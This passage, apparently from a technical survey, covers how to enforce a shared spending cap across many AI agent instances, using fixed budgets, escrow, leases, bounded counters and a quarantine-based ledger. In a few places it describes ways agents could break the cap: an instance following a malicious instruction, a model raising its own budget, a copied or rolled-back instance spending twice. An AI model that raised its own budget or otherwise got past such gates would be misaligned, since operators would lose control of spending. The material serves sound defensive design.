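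A reserve recovers part of the loss if instances can draw on it. The next table shows the running example with Ye and Tan's suggested percentages.

| Arrangement | Demand refused |
|---|---|
| Equal budgets, no reserve | 13% |
| Equal budgets, 10% reserve that nobody uses | 18% |
| Equal budgets, 10% reserve available on request | 7% |
| Equal budgets, 15% reserve available on request | 4% |
| Everything in one shared pool | 0.002% |

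The 10% reserve reduces each fixed budget to 10.35 units, so instances run out more often. On an average day they need 182 units beyond their budgets, and the reserve supplies 115 of them. Those units go only to instances that have run out, so none are stranded as long as demand lasts. But an instance has to contact whoever holds the reserve, so the arrangement now requires messages. A reserve kept purely as a safety margin makes refusals more common, and the cap doesn't need one if charges are sound and the gate reserves the maximum.

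### When copies need more at the same time

The pool has an advantage only when some instances need more while others need less. But copies of one model can all need more at the same time. They may react the same way to an event, like the purchasing agents in Mohammadi's simulation. A slow outside service may make them all retry, or a change to their shared instructions may make every task longer.

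If every pair of instances has correlation ρ, the variance of the fleet's total is

N × σ² × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ].

With N = 100, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the standard deviation from 50 to 165. Demand then exceeds the pool on about 18% of days.

| Correlation between instances | Days when the pool runs out | Demand the pool refuses | Demand equal budgets refuse |
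|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.002% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 0.04% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.6% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 7.9% | 13% |
| 1 | 38% | 13% | 13% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice between any two instances, but it makes the pool run out about twelve times as often. Average refusals under equal budgets don't change, because each instance's refusals depend only on its own need. At a correlation of 1, all instances need the same amount every day, so the pool has no advantage over equal budgets.

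At a correlation of 0.1, the pool still refuses far less than equal budgets do, but it is no longer reliable. An operator who assumed independence would expect one shortage every two years but would get more than one a week.

An operator can estimate the correlation from past records by dividing the variance of the fleet's daily total by the sum of the instances' separate variances. If the instances have equal variances, this ratio is 1 + (N − 1)ρ. But the correlation alone doesn't determine how often the pool runs out. Suppose needs are independent except that on one day in 50 an event adds 10 units to every instance's need. The correlation is then about 0.07. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put the total above 1,150 on 19% of days, but the total actually exceeds 1,150 on about 2%.

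On those few days, the fleet needs about 2,000 units. The pool refuses about 850 of them and equal budgets refuse about 859, so sharing barely reduces refusals. But equal budgets give nearly every instance its 11.5 units, while a pool that serves requests in order of arrival may give everything to the instances that act first.

### Losses in multi-agent planning

Planning researchers have compared fixed shares with shared control for robots, vehicles and power grids. They usually model each agent as a *Markov decision process*, in which the agent's state and action determine its reward and the probabilities of its next state. In *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021) survey methods for agents that are independent except that they share a limited resource. They call issuing fixed budgets in advance *preallocation*.

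The survey distinguishes *deterministic* preallocation, which keeps each agent within its share whatever happens, from *stochastic* preallocation, which requires only that each agent's average use stays within its share. The stochastic form is much easier to optimise. In one method, a coordinator sets a penalty per unit of the resource used, every agent finds the plan with the highest expected reward after subtracting the penalty for its expected use, and the coordinator adjusts the penalty and repeats. The final solution may tell an agent to choose between several plans at random. But a fleet whose average use exactly equals the cap may exceed it on half of all days, so de Nijs and colleagues conclude that only deterministic preallocation can handle a hard limit without communication.

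They say the waste arises because preallocation assigns the resource "under maximum uncertainty", before anyone knows how events will turn out, so an agent may be unable to use its share.

There is no general limit on this loss. Suppose that each day one of N instances, picked at random, gets a job that needs the whole cap, and the others have nothing to do. With a shared pool, that instance can complete the job every day. The best fixed split gives the entire cap to one instance, so the job is completed on only one day in N on average. If the budgets are equal, no instance can ever complete it.

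Measured losses can also be very small. In *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Low and colleagues simulated pairs of robots on a grid. In one task, each robot had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle, and the pair could have at most a 20% chance of failure. The team earned 2 points for every step the robots spent in different squares and 1 point for every step in the same square. The researchers allotted each robot a fixed 10% chance of failure. Each robot's planner assumed that the other robot would stay within its allotment but otherwise do whatever lowered the team's reward most.

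| Task | Permitted failure chance | Reward, compared with joint planning | Planning speed, compared with joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, avoid an obstacle | 20%, split 10 and 10 | 97.9–98.6% | 51–595 times faster |
| Visit two places in order, avoid an obstacle | 10%, split 5 and 5 | 98.6–99.8% | 119–686 times faster |

On the largest grid in the first task, separate planning took 57 seconds and joint planning took nine and a half hours. The time saved grew with the size of the problem, as it did with several of the contract methods described earlier.

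Dividing the limit on failures probably reduced the reward only slightly because the limit hardly restricted what the robots could earn in these tasks. Each larger grid gave the robots one more step, and the reward from joint planning rose by 2 points each time, the most that a step can earn. The limit in the running example is much more restrictive, because instances often need more than their budgets. Kalagarla and colleagues also tested only two robots and did not try unequal shares.

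Sometimes the cap itself is uncertain, for example because other customers use the same power supply or service quota. *Preallocation and Planning under Stochastic Resource Constraints* (de Nijs, Spaan and de Weerdt, 2018) extends two planning methods to such cases. In tests covering search and rescue and the control of devices on a limited power supply, plans that considered every possible limit achieved significantly more than plans based on the average limit, and broke the limit less often. More frequent replanning and communication improved the results further.

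If a fleet must never exceed its cap, its fixed budgets can sum to at most the lowest value the cap might take. If a daily quota varies between 900 and 1,400 units, instances that cannot learn the day's figure can share only 900.

### Fleets of unknown size

All the rules so far require the number of instances, N, to be known in advance. The survey by de Nijs and colleagues likewise assumes a fixed set of agents. An operator who starts instances as work arrives has to divide the cap without knowing N.

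One option is to set budgets for the largest possible fleet. If there could be 200 instances, each gets 5.75 units. When only 100 are running, they can use at most half the cap and must refuse about 48% of their demand.

Another option is to issue a fixed number of slots. With 100 slots of 11.5 units, the 101st instance waits until another one finishes. It then gets whatever budget that instance left unused, so an instance that starts late in the day may get very little. This keeps the budgets at a useful size but delays new work even when the fleet is well below its cap.

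A fleet can also admit an unlimited number of instances by making each budget smaller than the last. If the nth instance to start gets B/(n(n + 1)) units, the first n budgets sum to B × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always less than B. In the running example, the first instance gets 575 units, the tenth about 10.5 and the hundredth about 0.11. Any rule of this kind eventually leaves new instances with almost nothing, because infinitely many budgets can have a finite sum only if they shrink towards zero.

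The most practical fixed arrangement is usually the tree described earlier, in which an instance that starts another takes the new instance's budget out of its own. The operator then only needs to know how many instances start at the top of the tree.

### When fixed budgets are worth the waste

Fixed budgets need no messages while the fleet is running. De Nijs and colleagues note that agents on a rescue mission in hostile surroundings may be unable to contact each other, and that a local outage in a power grid can also disable the communication network. An instance with its own budget and gate can keep working in such conditions. With a central ledger, it would have to stop or risk exceeding the cap.

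The proof also remains simple addition. Once budgets can move, it has to cover every transfer as well, including transfers that fail halfway.

Fixed budgets also limit the damage from a single faulty instance. If a bug makes one instance repeat an action that uses many units all morning, it could use up a shared pool of 1,150 units and leave nothing for the other 99. With equal budgets, its gate stops it at 11.5 units, or 1% of the cap. The same limit applies to an instance that follows a malicious instruction. Optimised budgets can weaken this protection. In the firefighting example, the water tanker alone holds 99.2% of the permitted risk, so a designer who optimises the shares may also want to set a maximum for each instance.

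In exchange for these advantages, fixed budgets refuse some demand, and how much depends mainly on how tight the cap is. When the average need is 1,000 units, equal budgets refuse 13% of demand under a cap of 1,150, about 4% under a cap of 1,500 and only 0.4% under a cap of 2,000. An operator whose cap is twice the average need can therefore keep fixed budgets and refuse almost no demand. The case for letting budgets change is strong when the cap is tighter or demand is very uneven. Amazon's database service DynamoDB began with fixed shares and later moved away from them.

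## Moving budget between instances

With fixed budgets, some instances run out while others have budget to spare. *Reallocation* means moving budget between instances, or to and from a shared pool, while the fleet is running. If budget could move instantly, refusals in the running example would fall from 13% of demand to 0.002%, the same as with a shared pool. In practice, every move takes at least one message, and some moves make an instance wait for a reply.

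### A contract for a budget that changes

Let b_i(t) be the budget that instance i has received for the day by step t, less whatever it has given away. Let c_i(t) be its charges so far and q_i(t) its reservations for running actions. Some of the cap may also sit in a pool, P(t), or in messages on their way between instances, M(t). Conservation then requires that at every step

b_1(t) + … + b_N(t) + P(t) + M(t) = B.

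Each instance now guarantees three things:

- It keeps c_i(t) + q_i(t) ≤ b_i(t).
- It gives away only budget that it has neither used nor reserved, and lowers b_i before it sends the message.
- It raises b_i only when budget arrives, and by exactly the amount that arrives.

In return, it assumes that the other instances and the pool follow the same rules, and that no message delivers the same budget twice.

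The proof is again an induction over steps. The budgets, the pool and the messages add up to B at the start of the day. A charge doesn't change any budget. Giving away x units moves x from b_i to M, and receiving them moves x from M to b_j, so the total stays B. Since every instance's charges are within its budget, the fleet's charges are within B.

With fixed budgets, the operator could confirm the assumption once by adding up the budgets. When budgets can move, the assumption depends on how every participant behaves all day, and one instance that raises its own budget by 50 units can break the cap for the whole fleet. The gates should therefore carry out transfers. A model may request budget, but it should not be able to change b_i.

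### Setting budget aside in one account

The simplest arrangement keeps the unused budget in one place. O'Neil (1986), in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, studied databases in which many users change the same number, such as the quantity of an item in stock. These databases usually locked the number, so everyone else had to wait until the first user's transaction finished. This wait is tolerable if it lasts a fraction of a second, but not if the transaction depends on a person making a decision.

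An older method called Fast Path avoided holding locks for long by checking the stock twice, once when the program made its request and again when it finished. The second check could fail, so a program might do all its work and then have to abandon it.

When the program asks for a quantity, O'Neil's method first checks that the program will be able to use it later, no matter which earlier reservations are carried out or in what order. If so, the system takes the quantity out of the stock immediately and records who holds the reservation and for how much. When the transaction ends, the system either applies that record or discards it.

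Suppose the fleet has used 1,100 of its 1,150 units. One instance requests 30, and the system sets them aside. A second instance requests 25, and the system refuses because only 20 would remain if the first used all 30. The first may end up using only 5, but the system can grant the second request only if those units will be available however many the first uses. For the same reason, the system cannot lend out a refund that somebody might still cancel.

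This applies the reservation rule from the section on gates to the whole fleet's budget. The system locks the budget figure only while it checks and records each request, so a slow task doesn't hold up the others. But every instance still has to reach the same account before it can act.

### Moving limits with one-way messages

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives each site its own limit and lets the sites adjust these limits by exchanging messages. In one example, two air bases must together keep at least 100 aircraft. If each has 80 and must keep 50, each can send away 30 without consulting the other.

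For a spending cap, the protocol treats lowering an instance's own budget as safe and raising it as unsafe, so an instance that wants to raise its budget has to wait until another has lowered its own. Suppose two instances have 11.5 units each, for a total of 23, and the second needs 14.5. The first has to lower its budget to 8.5 before the second can raise its own.

1. Instance 2 asks instance 1 for 3 units.
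2. Instance 1 has used only 5 units, so it agrees and lowers its budget to 8.5. The two budgets now sum to 20.
3. Instance 1 sends a message transferring 3 units. It needs no reply and can carry on working.
4. When the message arrives, instance 2 raises its budget to 14.5, and the sum is 23 again.

The sum never exceeds 23. If instance 2 had raised its budget first, the sum would have been 26 until instance 1 lowered its own. Instance 1 could also have refused at the second step. The traditional alternative, *two-phase commit*, takes two rounds of messages and locks the data at both sites. A failure partway through can leave both sites unable to determine whether the change went ahead.

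Each message contains the size of the change rather than the new limit, so transfers of 3 and 2 units have the same effect in either order. An earlier protocol by Carvalho and Roucairol sent the limits themselves, so it needed counters and acknowledgements to prevent a delayed message from replacing a newer limit with an older one. If the message in step 3 never arrives, 3 units become unusable but the cap still holds. The next section covers such losses.

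The protocol doesn't specify when to move budget or how much. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina suggest moving it when a site gets close to its limit and splitting the spare amount evenly. If one instance has 1 unit left and another has 8, each would end up with 4.5.

The same method works when the cap itself can change. In another of the paper's examples, headquarters sets a project's budget, which is currently 20, and the project has spent nothing. If both sites set their limits at 10, the project can spend up to 10 and headquarters can cut the budget to as little as 10 without either messaging the other. An operator whose outside quota might fall during the day could use this method to keep the fleet's spending below whatever the quota becomes.

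### Many holders with outdated information

When there are many instances, each usually has outdated information about the others. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) describes a *bounded counter* that stays within its limit even when this happens. Several data centres each hold a copy of the counter and the right to use up part of it. The paper's example has three copies, shown here as budgets.

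| Holder | Issued | Received from others | Given away | Spent | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |

In total, the system has issued 31 units, of which the holders have spent 11 and still have 20.

Only holder i can record what holder i has spent or given away, so its own copy includes all its outgoings. That copy may be missing budget that is still on its way to holder i, so its estimate of what it has left may be too low but never too high. When two holders exchange copies, each keeps the larger value for every entry, which works because the recorded amounts never decrease.

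Holders transfer budget in the background, before they run out. When a holder's budget falls below a threshold, it asks a holder with more budget for half the difference between them, and the other holder never gives more than half of what it has. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018), which uses the same data type, describes this as moving communication off the critical path.

Balegas and colleagues tested the counter in data centres in the eastern US, the western US and Europe, where a message and its reply took 80 to 163 milliseconds. They started it at 6,000 and had five clients subtract from it until nothing was left. Most operations were fast, but a few were slow because a data centre had to fetch budget from another while a client waited. These slow operations became more common towards the end. In a related test, the bounded counter never went past its limit, but an ordinary replicated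 counter did, even though its clients checked the value before each subtraction. The excess grew with the number of clients.

Repeated halving could leave an AI fleet's budget in pieces too small to use, a problem this test didn't show. If 100 instances have 3 units each, the fleet has 300 units left, but no instance can start an action that might use 6. The transfer rule should therefore move enough for a whole action or nothing.

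The full record also grows with the square of the number of holders, so 100 instances would need 10,000 entries for transfers alone. Balegas and colleagues show how to reduce this to about four entries per holder, or 400 at each instance.

### Leasing budget from a pool

A central pool can hold the spare budget so that instances don't have to search for a donor. The pool lends an instance some units for a limited time, an arrangement called a *lease*. The instance spends them without contacting the pool each time, asks for more if it runs out, and returns what is left when it finishes.

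Ye and Tan's contracts can support this arrangement. Activating a contract reserves its resources for a stated duration. The contract ends in exactly one of four ways (fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled), so there is always a definite point when the system can release unused resources.

The size of the lease determines how well this works. Suppose the instances in the running example lease q units at a time and return leftovers only at the end of the day. Each finishes with about q/2 units unused, so on an average day the pool must issue roughly 1,000 + 100 × q/2 units.

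| Units per lease | Units the pool must issue | Messages, counting replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1,150 | about 770 |
| 6 | 1,300 | about 430 |

Leases of 6 units would exhaust the pool on an ordinary day, even though the fleet needs only 1,000 units. Leases of 2 units would fit, but they are too small for an instance whose actions might use 6. Larger leases are practical if instances return unused units promptly and finish at different times.

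A lease needs an expiry time in case its holder stops responding. For expiry to prevent further spending, both clocks must run at nearly the same rate, and the gate must not start an action that could still incur charges after the lease expires. Expiry does not show how much the holder has already spent. A silent instance with a lease of 6 may have used none or all of it, so the pool must count all 6 as spent until it has a reliable record.

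Leases are more useful for resources that instances occupy and then release, such as one of ten slots for running simultaneous jobs. When the lease expires, the pool can safely lend the whole slot again.

### Where instances have to wait

*Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) defines the condition under which separate copies of a system can act without waiting for each other. Heng applied this condition to agents' spending. Two copies start from the same valid state and change independently, each remaining valid by its own check. The operations are *invariant-confluent* if, for any such starting state, merging the results always gives another valid state.

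Bailis and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that every copy can accept operations using only local information, without coordination, and that the copies will eventually agree on a valid state. Additions to a counter with an upper limit don't meet the condition, since two copies could each accept a spend of 6 and together exceed a cap of 10, but subtractions do.

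Applied to budgets, the test gives a different answer for each kind of action.

| Action | Does it need coordination? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use one's own budget | No | No other instance can use the same units |
| Give budget away | No | It only reduces what the giver can use |
| Take budget from a pool | Yes | Two instances could take the same units |
| Reclaim budget from a silent holder | Yes | The holder could still be using it |

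An instance can safely give away budget at any time, but the recipient can't use it until the message arrives. If the recipient runs out before then, it has to wait or refuse work. Asking another instance for budget takes longer, because it requires a request as well as a transfer. Sending budget early therefore works better than waiting for a late request, provided that someone can predict which instances will need it.

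One program can coordinate a pool simply by handling requests one at a time. Reclaiming budget requires the holder to give it up, either when asked or by accepting an expiry time in advance.

*Stingray* (2025), which processes payments from accounts that must not go below zero, says the comparison with zero makes such counters harder to handle than ordinary replicated data. Additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, but whether a payment fits may depend on which payments came before it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for AI agents, since spending in one place removes an option elsewhere. Its protocol assigns each part of the budget to one holder in advance. Bailis and colleagues describe the same remedy with a balance of $100 split among five servers. Each server can pay out $20 on its own, and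 the servers need to coordinate only to replenish their shares.

The waiting matters more when the servers are farther apart. If a check takes d seconds and the next one has to wait for it, the system can handle at most 1/d checks a second. Bailis and colleagues calculate a limit of 12 commitments a second between Virginia and Oregon, and about 2 a second across eight regions around the world. Between two servers in one data centre, the limit is 668 or 1,125 a second, depending on the method.

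If 100 AI instances each take one charged action every 10 seconds, the fleet needs 10 checks a second, which is easy within one data centre and just possible between Virginia and Oregon. For a fleet of this size, the stronger reason to avoid coordination is that it makes instances stop whenever they can't reach the pool.

### Counting the messages

An instance that requests budget one unit at a time needs two messages per unit, a request and a reply. Larger allowances take fewer messages but can leave unused budget with instances that don't need it. A scheme from distributed monitoring eases this tradeoff by starting with large allowances and shrinking them as total usage nears the cap. It builds on *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (2008), in which Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi studied how a coordinator can detect that a total has passed a threshold without receiving a report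 of every event.

Suppose R units remain and k instances share them. The coordinator gives each instance R/(2k) units, and any instance that uses up its allowance asks for another of the same size. The coordinator grants the first k − 1 requests, and the kth request ends the round. The coordinator then asks every instance how much it has used, takes back the rest, and starts a new round with whatever remains. After reporting, an instance must wait for its new allowance before it uses more units.

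The total cannot reach R during a round. The coordinator issues k allowances at the start and at most k − 1 afterwards, and

(2k − 1) × R/(2k) = R − R/(2k) < R.

This holds even if one instance makes all the requests. An instance makes a request only after using up a full allowance, so by the kth request the fleet has used at least k × R/(2k) = R/2. Each round therefore cuts the remainder by at least half.

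After about log₂(R/k) rounds, roughly one unit per instance is left, and the coordinator can hand these out singly. A round takes about 5k messages: k requests, k replies, k questions about usage, k reports and k new allowances. The total is therefore about

5k × log₂(R/k).

| Instances | Units | One request per unit | Countdown scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 330 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | about 830 |
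| 100 | 1,150 | 2,300 | about 1,760 |

The saving is very large when each instance has a budget of thousands of units. In the running example, where each has only about 11, the scheme saves less than a quarter of the messages. It may save none if actions are large. When every action uses 6 units, the cap covers 191 actions, so a central ledger needs only 382 messages for the day. The countdown scheme would begin with allowances of 5.75 units, which is too small for one action.

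### Setting a price instead

A coordinator could also influence use by setting a price per unit of budget and letting each instance decide how much is worth using. Ono and Williams divided risk between aircraft this way. Prices direct budget to the most valuable work without the coordinator having to know what each instance is doing. But a price limits total use only if the coordinator knows how the instances will respond to it.

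Suppose the fleet would use 2,000 − 100p units a day at price p. A price of 8.5 brings use down to 1,150. Then an event raises every instance's need by 10 units, and the fleet's demand becomes 3,000 − 100p. At the old price, the fleet now uses 2,150 units a day, which is nearly 42 units an hour too many. If the coordinator corrects half the remaining excess every hour, the fleet uses about 42 + 21 + 10 + … = 83 units too many before the price settles. A fleet that was on course to use its full cap of 1,150 would finish at 1,233.

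The coordinator could raise the price further to make up the difference, but not if the event happens late in the day. Models may also respond to a price as unreliably as they respond to a stated budget.

Ono and Williams avoided this overshoot because their agents bargained before the mission and acted only once supply and demand matched. A running fleet can do something similar by using prices to decide which instances receive budget and gates to hold each instance to its amount. A wrong price then sends budget to less valuable work, but it cannot make the fleet exceed the cap.

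### DynamoDB and shared throughput

*Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, USENIX Annual Technical Conference, 2022) describes how the database service moved from fixed shares to a central pool. Customers buy a certain rate of reads and writes for a table, which DynamoDB stores in several partitions on different servers. DynamoDB originally divided that rate equally among the partitions.

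Real traffic was uneven, so busy partitions refused customers' requests while others had spare capacity, even though the table as a whole was within its limit. Splitting a busy partition could make this worse, because each half received only half of the old share while most of the traffic might still go to one of them.

Amazon's engineers first let a partition save up to 300 seconds of unused capacity for later bursts. They then added a mechanism that raised a partition's share. It removed more than 99.99% of the refusals caused by uneven traffic, but it acted only after the partition had begun refusing customers' requests.

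The eventual solution, *global admission control*, tracks use across the whole table. The servers that receive customers' requests hold small supplies of time-limited tokens and fetch more from a central service every few seconds, so most requests need no central check. Each partition also keeps its own limit so that one customer can't overload a storage server.

This design resembles the leasing scheme, but its guarantee is too weak for a cap on irreversible effects. The central service estimates total use from what the request servers report and keeps no permanent record, so it can restart without interrupting the database. A brief error in a limit on requests per second usually does little harm. For a cap on money or damage, however, the pool would have to store every lease permanently, because losing the record of one could lead it to issue the same units twice.

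### A central gateway for AI calls

If every charged action passes through a central gate, the operator may not need to move budgets. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gateway at PayPal, which serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models. Its budgets can apply to a person or a workflow, and a workflow budget limits the combined spending of everyone who uses that workflow.

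In a benchmark at more than 2,200 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Both delays are small next to a model call that lasts seconds. However, Sasidharan and colleagues don't list the spending check among the benchmark's steps, so enforcing a budget centrally may add more delay than these figures show.

The gateway checks recorded spending before a call and adds the call's cost afterwards, so simultaneous calls can overshoot a budget, as they did in Khan's test with three workers. A company may tolerate small overruns on a bill, but a strict cap would require the gateway to reserve money from the budget before each call.

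Central control also means that one outage stops every instance, because the gateway rejects requests when the service that makes these decisions is unavailable. Sasidharan and colleagues report availability of 99.999% by PayPal's own measure, which would allow about five minutes of downtime a year. A smaller organization may not achieve that, but it could give each instance a small budget to use during an outage, provided that the central ledger has already deducted those units and the instance's own gate can enforce the budget.

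## Keeping the total right when messages are lost or instances fail

Moving budget between instances is riskier when messages are lost. Suppose a coordinator has two units, enough for two payments, and gives one each to workers A and B.

1. B uses its unit to make a payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the reply never arrives.
3. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and gives A's unit to B.
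4. B makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

Two units have now covered three payments. The example comes from *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, in which Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang (2026) design a ledger that prevents this overspending.

The workers' budgets never added up to more than two, so a check on the budgets alone would find nothing wrong. Ye and Tan reported zero violations of that kind, but they did not test lost messages or crashes.

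A longer wait would not help either, because the coordinator receives nothing whether A's request never arrived or the payment succeeded and the reply is late. Reversing the extra payment might recover the money, but the reversal could fail, and the fleet would already have exceeded its cap.

### Six states for a unit of budget

The remedy is to keep counting an action against the cap until there is proof of what happened. Zhu and Wang divide the gate into a *ledger*, which records each instance's budget, and a *gateway*, which passes approved actions to outside services. Each unit in the ledger is in one of six states.

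| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | An instance may use the unit or give it away |
| In transit | The unit has left one instance and not yet reached another |
| Reserved | The ledger has set the unit aside for an action that it has not yet released |
| Quarantined | The action may have gone ahead, but its outcome is unknown |
| Committed | A receipt confirms that the action used the unit |
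| Forfeited | The operator has given up on learning the outcome, and nobody can use the unit again |

The six totals always add up to the amount issued, B. Suppose an instance with 11.5 units takes an action that could use up to 6 but uses 4.

| Step | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 11.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ledger reserves the maximum | 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
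| The ledger releases the action to the gateway | 5.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A receipt for 4 units arrives | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The simpler gate described earlier had one total for all reservations. The ledger splits that total into reserved and quarantined units because a crash has different consequences before and after the action is released. If the system crashes while units are reserved, the ledger's records prove that the action was never released, so the units can safely become available again. Once units are in quarantine, the action may have happened. A cleanup program that freed every old reservation without making this distinction would repeat the coordinator's mistake.

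The ledger must also record the quarantine before the gateway sends anything. If a crash comes between these two steps, 6 units stay in quarantine for an action that never happened. If the gateway sent first, a crash could leave a real action uncharged.

### Getting budget out of quarantine

Units can leave quarantine in three ways. A receipt commits the units the action used and returns the rest. Proof that the action did not happen, and never will, returns all of them. The operator can also forfeit the units. A receipt that arrives after that is recorded in the ledger, but the units stay forfeited.

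A request that the gateway has not seen may still be on its way, so the gateway has to install a *fence* before anyone can prove that the action will never happen. Each budget has a generation number, and after the fence the gateway rejects any new request with the old number. Any request it had not accepted by then can never take effect.

The fence does not cancel a request that the gateway accepted earlier, so the fence alone doesn't justify a refund. The coordinator in the opening example would need both the fence and confirmation from the gateway that the gateway had not accepted A's payment. Without both, A's unit stays in quarantine, B cannot make its second payment, and the total stays at two.

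When instance 1 sends 3 units to instance 2, as in the last section's example, the ledger moves them from available to in transit. They become available again only when instance 2 accepts them.

If the message is lost, the sender resends it with the same identifier. Each transfer has a shared record that starts as "pending" and changes once, to either "accepted" or "cancelled". A duplicate message that arrives after this change adds no budget. The record therefore enforces a condition that the last section's proof depends on, that no budget is delivered twice.

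A sender that gets no reply cannot take the 3 units back, because the recipient may have accepted them. It can cancel the transfer only if something guarantees that the recipient won't accept them later. Otherwise the units stay in transit, where neither instance can use them.

### When the ledger balances but the fleet overspends

We prove that the six totals add up to B by extending the last section's induction to cover crashes and repeated messages. The extension works because each move is a single transaction that either finishes or has no effect, and repeating a finished move changes nothing.

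This is conservation in the ledger, and it concerns only records. Conservation of real effects requires every real action to have its own reservation, large enough to cover what the action uses. Zhu and Wang prove that, under their assumptions,

(actual charges of settled actions) + (maximum charges of uncertain actions) ≤ committed + quarantined + forfeited ≤ B.

Here a forfeited action still counts at its maximum, even if a receipt arrives later. The result depends on four conditions, and if any one fails, the same unit can be used for two actions.

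| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Each unit belongs to one instance | Two instances reserve the same unit for different actions, and both actions go ahead with valid receipts |
| Each reservation covers one real action | One reservation leads to two payments at the provider, but the ledger has only one entry |
| Receipts report the full charge | An action uses one unit but its receipt reports zero, so the ledger returns the unit and another action uses it |
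| The gateway blocks old requests before anyone reuses their budget | The ledger gives the unit to a new action, and then the gateway accepts the old request too |

Many outside services already detect repeated requests by their identifiers. This helps with the second condition, but it doesn't stop two requests with different identifiers from using the same unit. The parts of the system also need the same definition of a repeated action. If the ledger retries a payment under a new identifier, a gateway that checks for the old one will treat it as a new payment.

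### Spending while cut off

A network failure can divide a fleet into groups that cannot contact each other. Suppose one unit remains in a shared pool when instances P and Q lose contact with the pool and with each other. It would be convenient if whichever instance needed the unit could still use it. Zhu and Wang show that no protocol can allow this and also guarantee the cap, by comparing three cases:

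- **Only P needs the unit.** The protocol has to let P use it.
- **Only Q needs the unit.** The protocol has to let Q use it.
- **Both need it.** P has exactly the same information as when it alone needed the unit, so it goes ahead. The same is true of Q, and together they spend two units.

Random choices don't help, because the coin tosses that let P act alone can occur together with those that let Q act alone, and then both act. The only solution is to decide before the failure which instance owns the unit, as the escrow and bounded-counter methods do.

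Budget assigned this way remains safe to use. Suppose each of the 100 instances holds 10 unused units and the pool holds 150. If a failure separates 40 instances from the pool, those 40 can use up to 400 units and the other 60 can use up to 750 with the pool's help, so the total cannot exceed 1,150. But an isolated instance that needs an eleventh unit may have to refuse work even if the pool still has plenty of units.

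An operator therefore has to give up something when the network fails.

| Arrangement | Isolated instances can keep working | Spare budget can go wherever it is needed | The cap always holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budgets | Yes, within their budgets | No | Yes |
| One central ledger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Each instance relies on the last total it saw | Yes | Yes | No |

Budgets that can move are a compromise. They are flexible while the network works and behave like fixed budgets when it fails.

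Relying on the last known total is especially dangerous because the overspending may be invisible afterwards. Two isolated instances that both saw "1 left" can each spend that unit and record "0 left". When the network recovers, their records match and look correct, even though the instances have spent two units.

### Budget lost to uncertainty

Quarantine can tie up a lot of budget if many actions become uncertain at once. Suppose each of the 100 instances has reserved 6 units for a running action when a shared payment provider stops replying. The fleet then has 600 units in quarantine, over half its cap, even if none of the payments went through.

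Under a daily cap, an action that is still uncertain at midnight might take effect the next day. Unless the gateway can rule that out, the operator should subtract the action's maximum charge from the next day's cap as well.

How much of this budget comes back depends on the outside service. Zhu and Wang distinguish three kinds:

- If the service recognises repeated requests, respects fences and answers questions about past requests, the ledger can usually settle an uncertain action once contact returns.
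- If it only issues receipts, a missing receipt may leave the units in quarantine or forfeited permanently.
- If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can still balance, but it cannot establish what the fleet really spent.

Services of the first kind therefore make sense for large actions. An operator can also keep small reserves in several locations and move budget before a planned disconnection.

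### Copies, snapshots and merges

These problems matter more for AI instances than for most programs because operators routinely copy instances, return them to earlier states and combine their work. An instance's context may include a note like "7 units left". If copying the instance also copied the right to spend those units, the two instances could spend 14 units between them. Affine types cannot prevent this when an operator starts a snapshot on another machine.

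The ledger should therefore hold the budget, and a new copy of an instance should get no budget by default. To give the copy 3 of the original's 7 units, the ledger transfers them in one transaction, leaving the original with 4. Both instances' contexts may still show 7 units, but the gate uses the ledger's balances.

#### Restarting from a snapshot

Many agent systems let users return an agent to an earlier saved state, or *checkpoint*, after an error. This return, usually called *rollback*, restores the agent's context and sometimes its files, but it does not undo what the agent did elsewhere. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) uses rollback to help agents recover from mistakes, but acknowledges that rollback cannot retract an email.

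Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested restoring an agent to a checkpoint from just before an irreversible action. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The services were simulated, but the problem is general because protection against duplicates usually relies on a retry being identical to the original request, and a language model may write it slightly differently. They also found reports of repeated or leftover side effects in all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

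Saving more often or in a different order does not fix this. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) concludes that agents also need outside support, such as transactions, reliable duplicate detection or permanent records of their effects. Few systems seem to address the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that only 27 of 435 works provide any way to roll back, and warns that recovery can revive permissions an agent has already used up.

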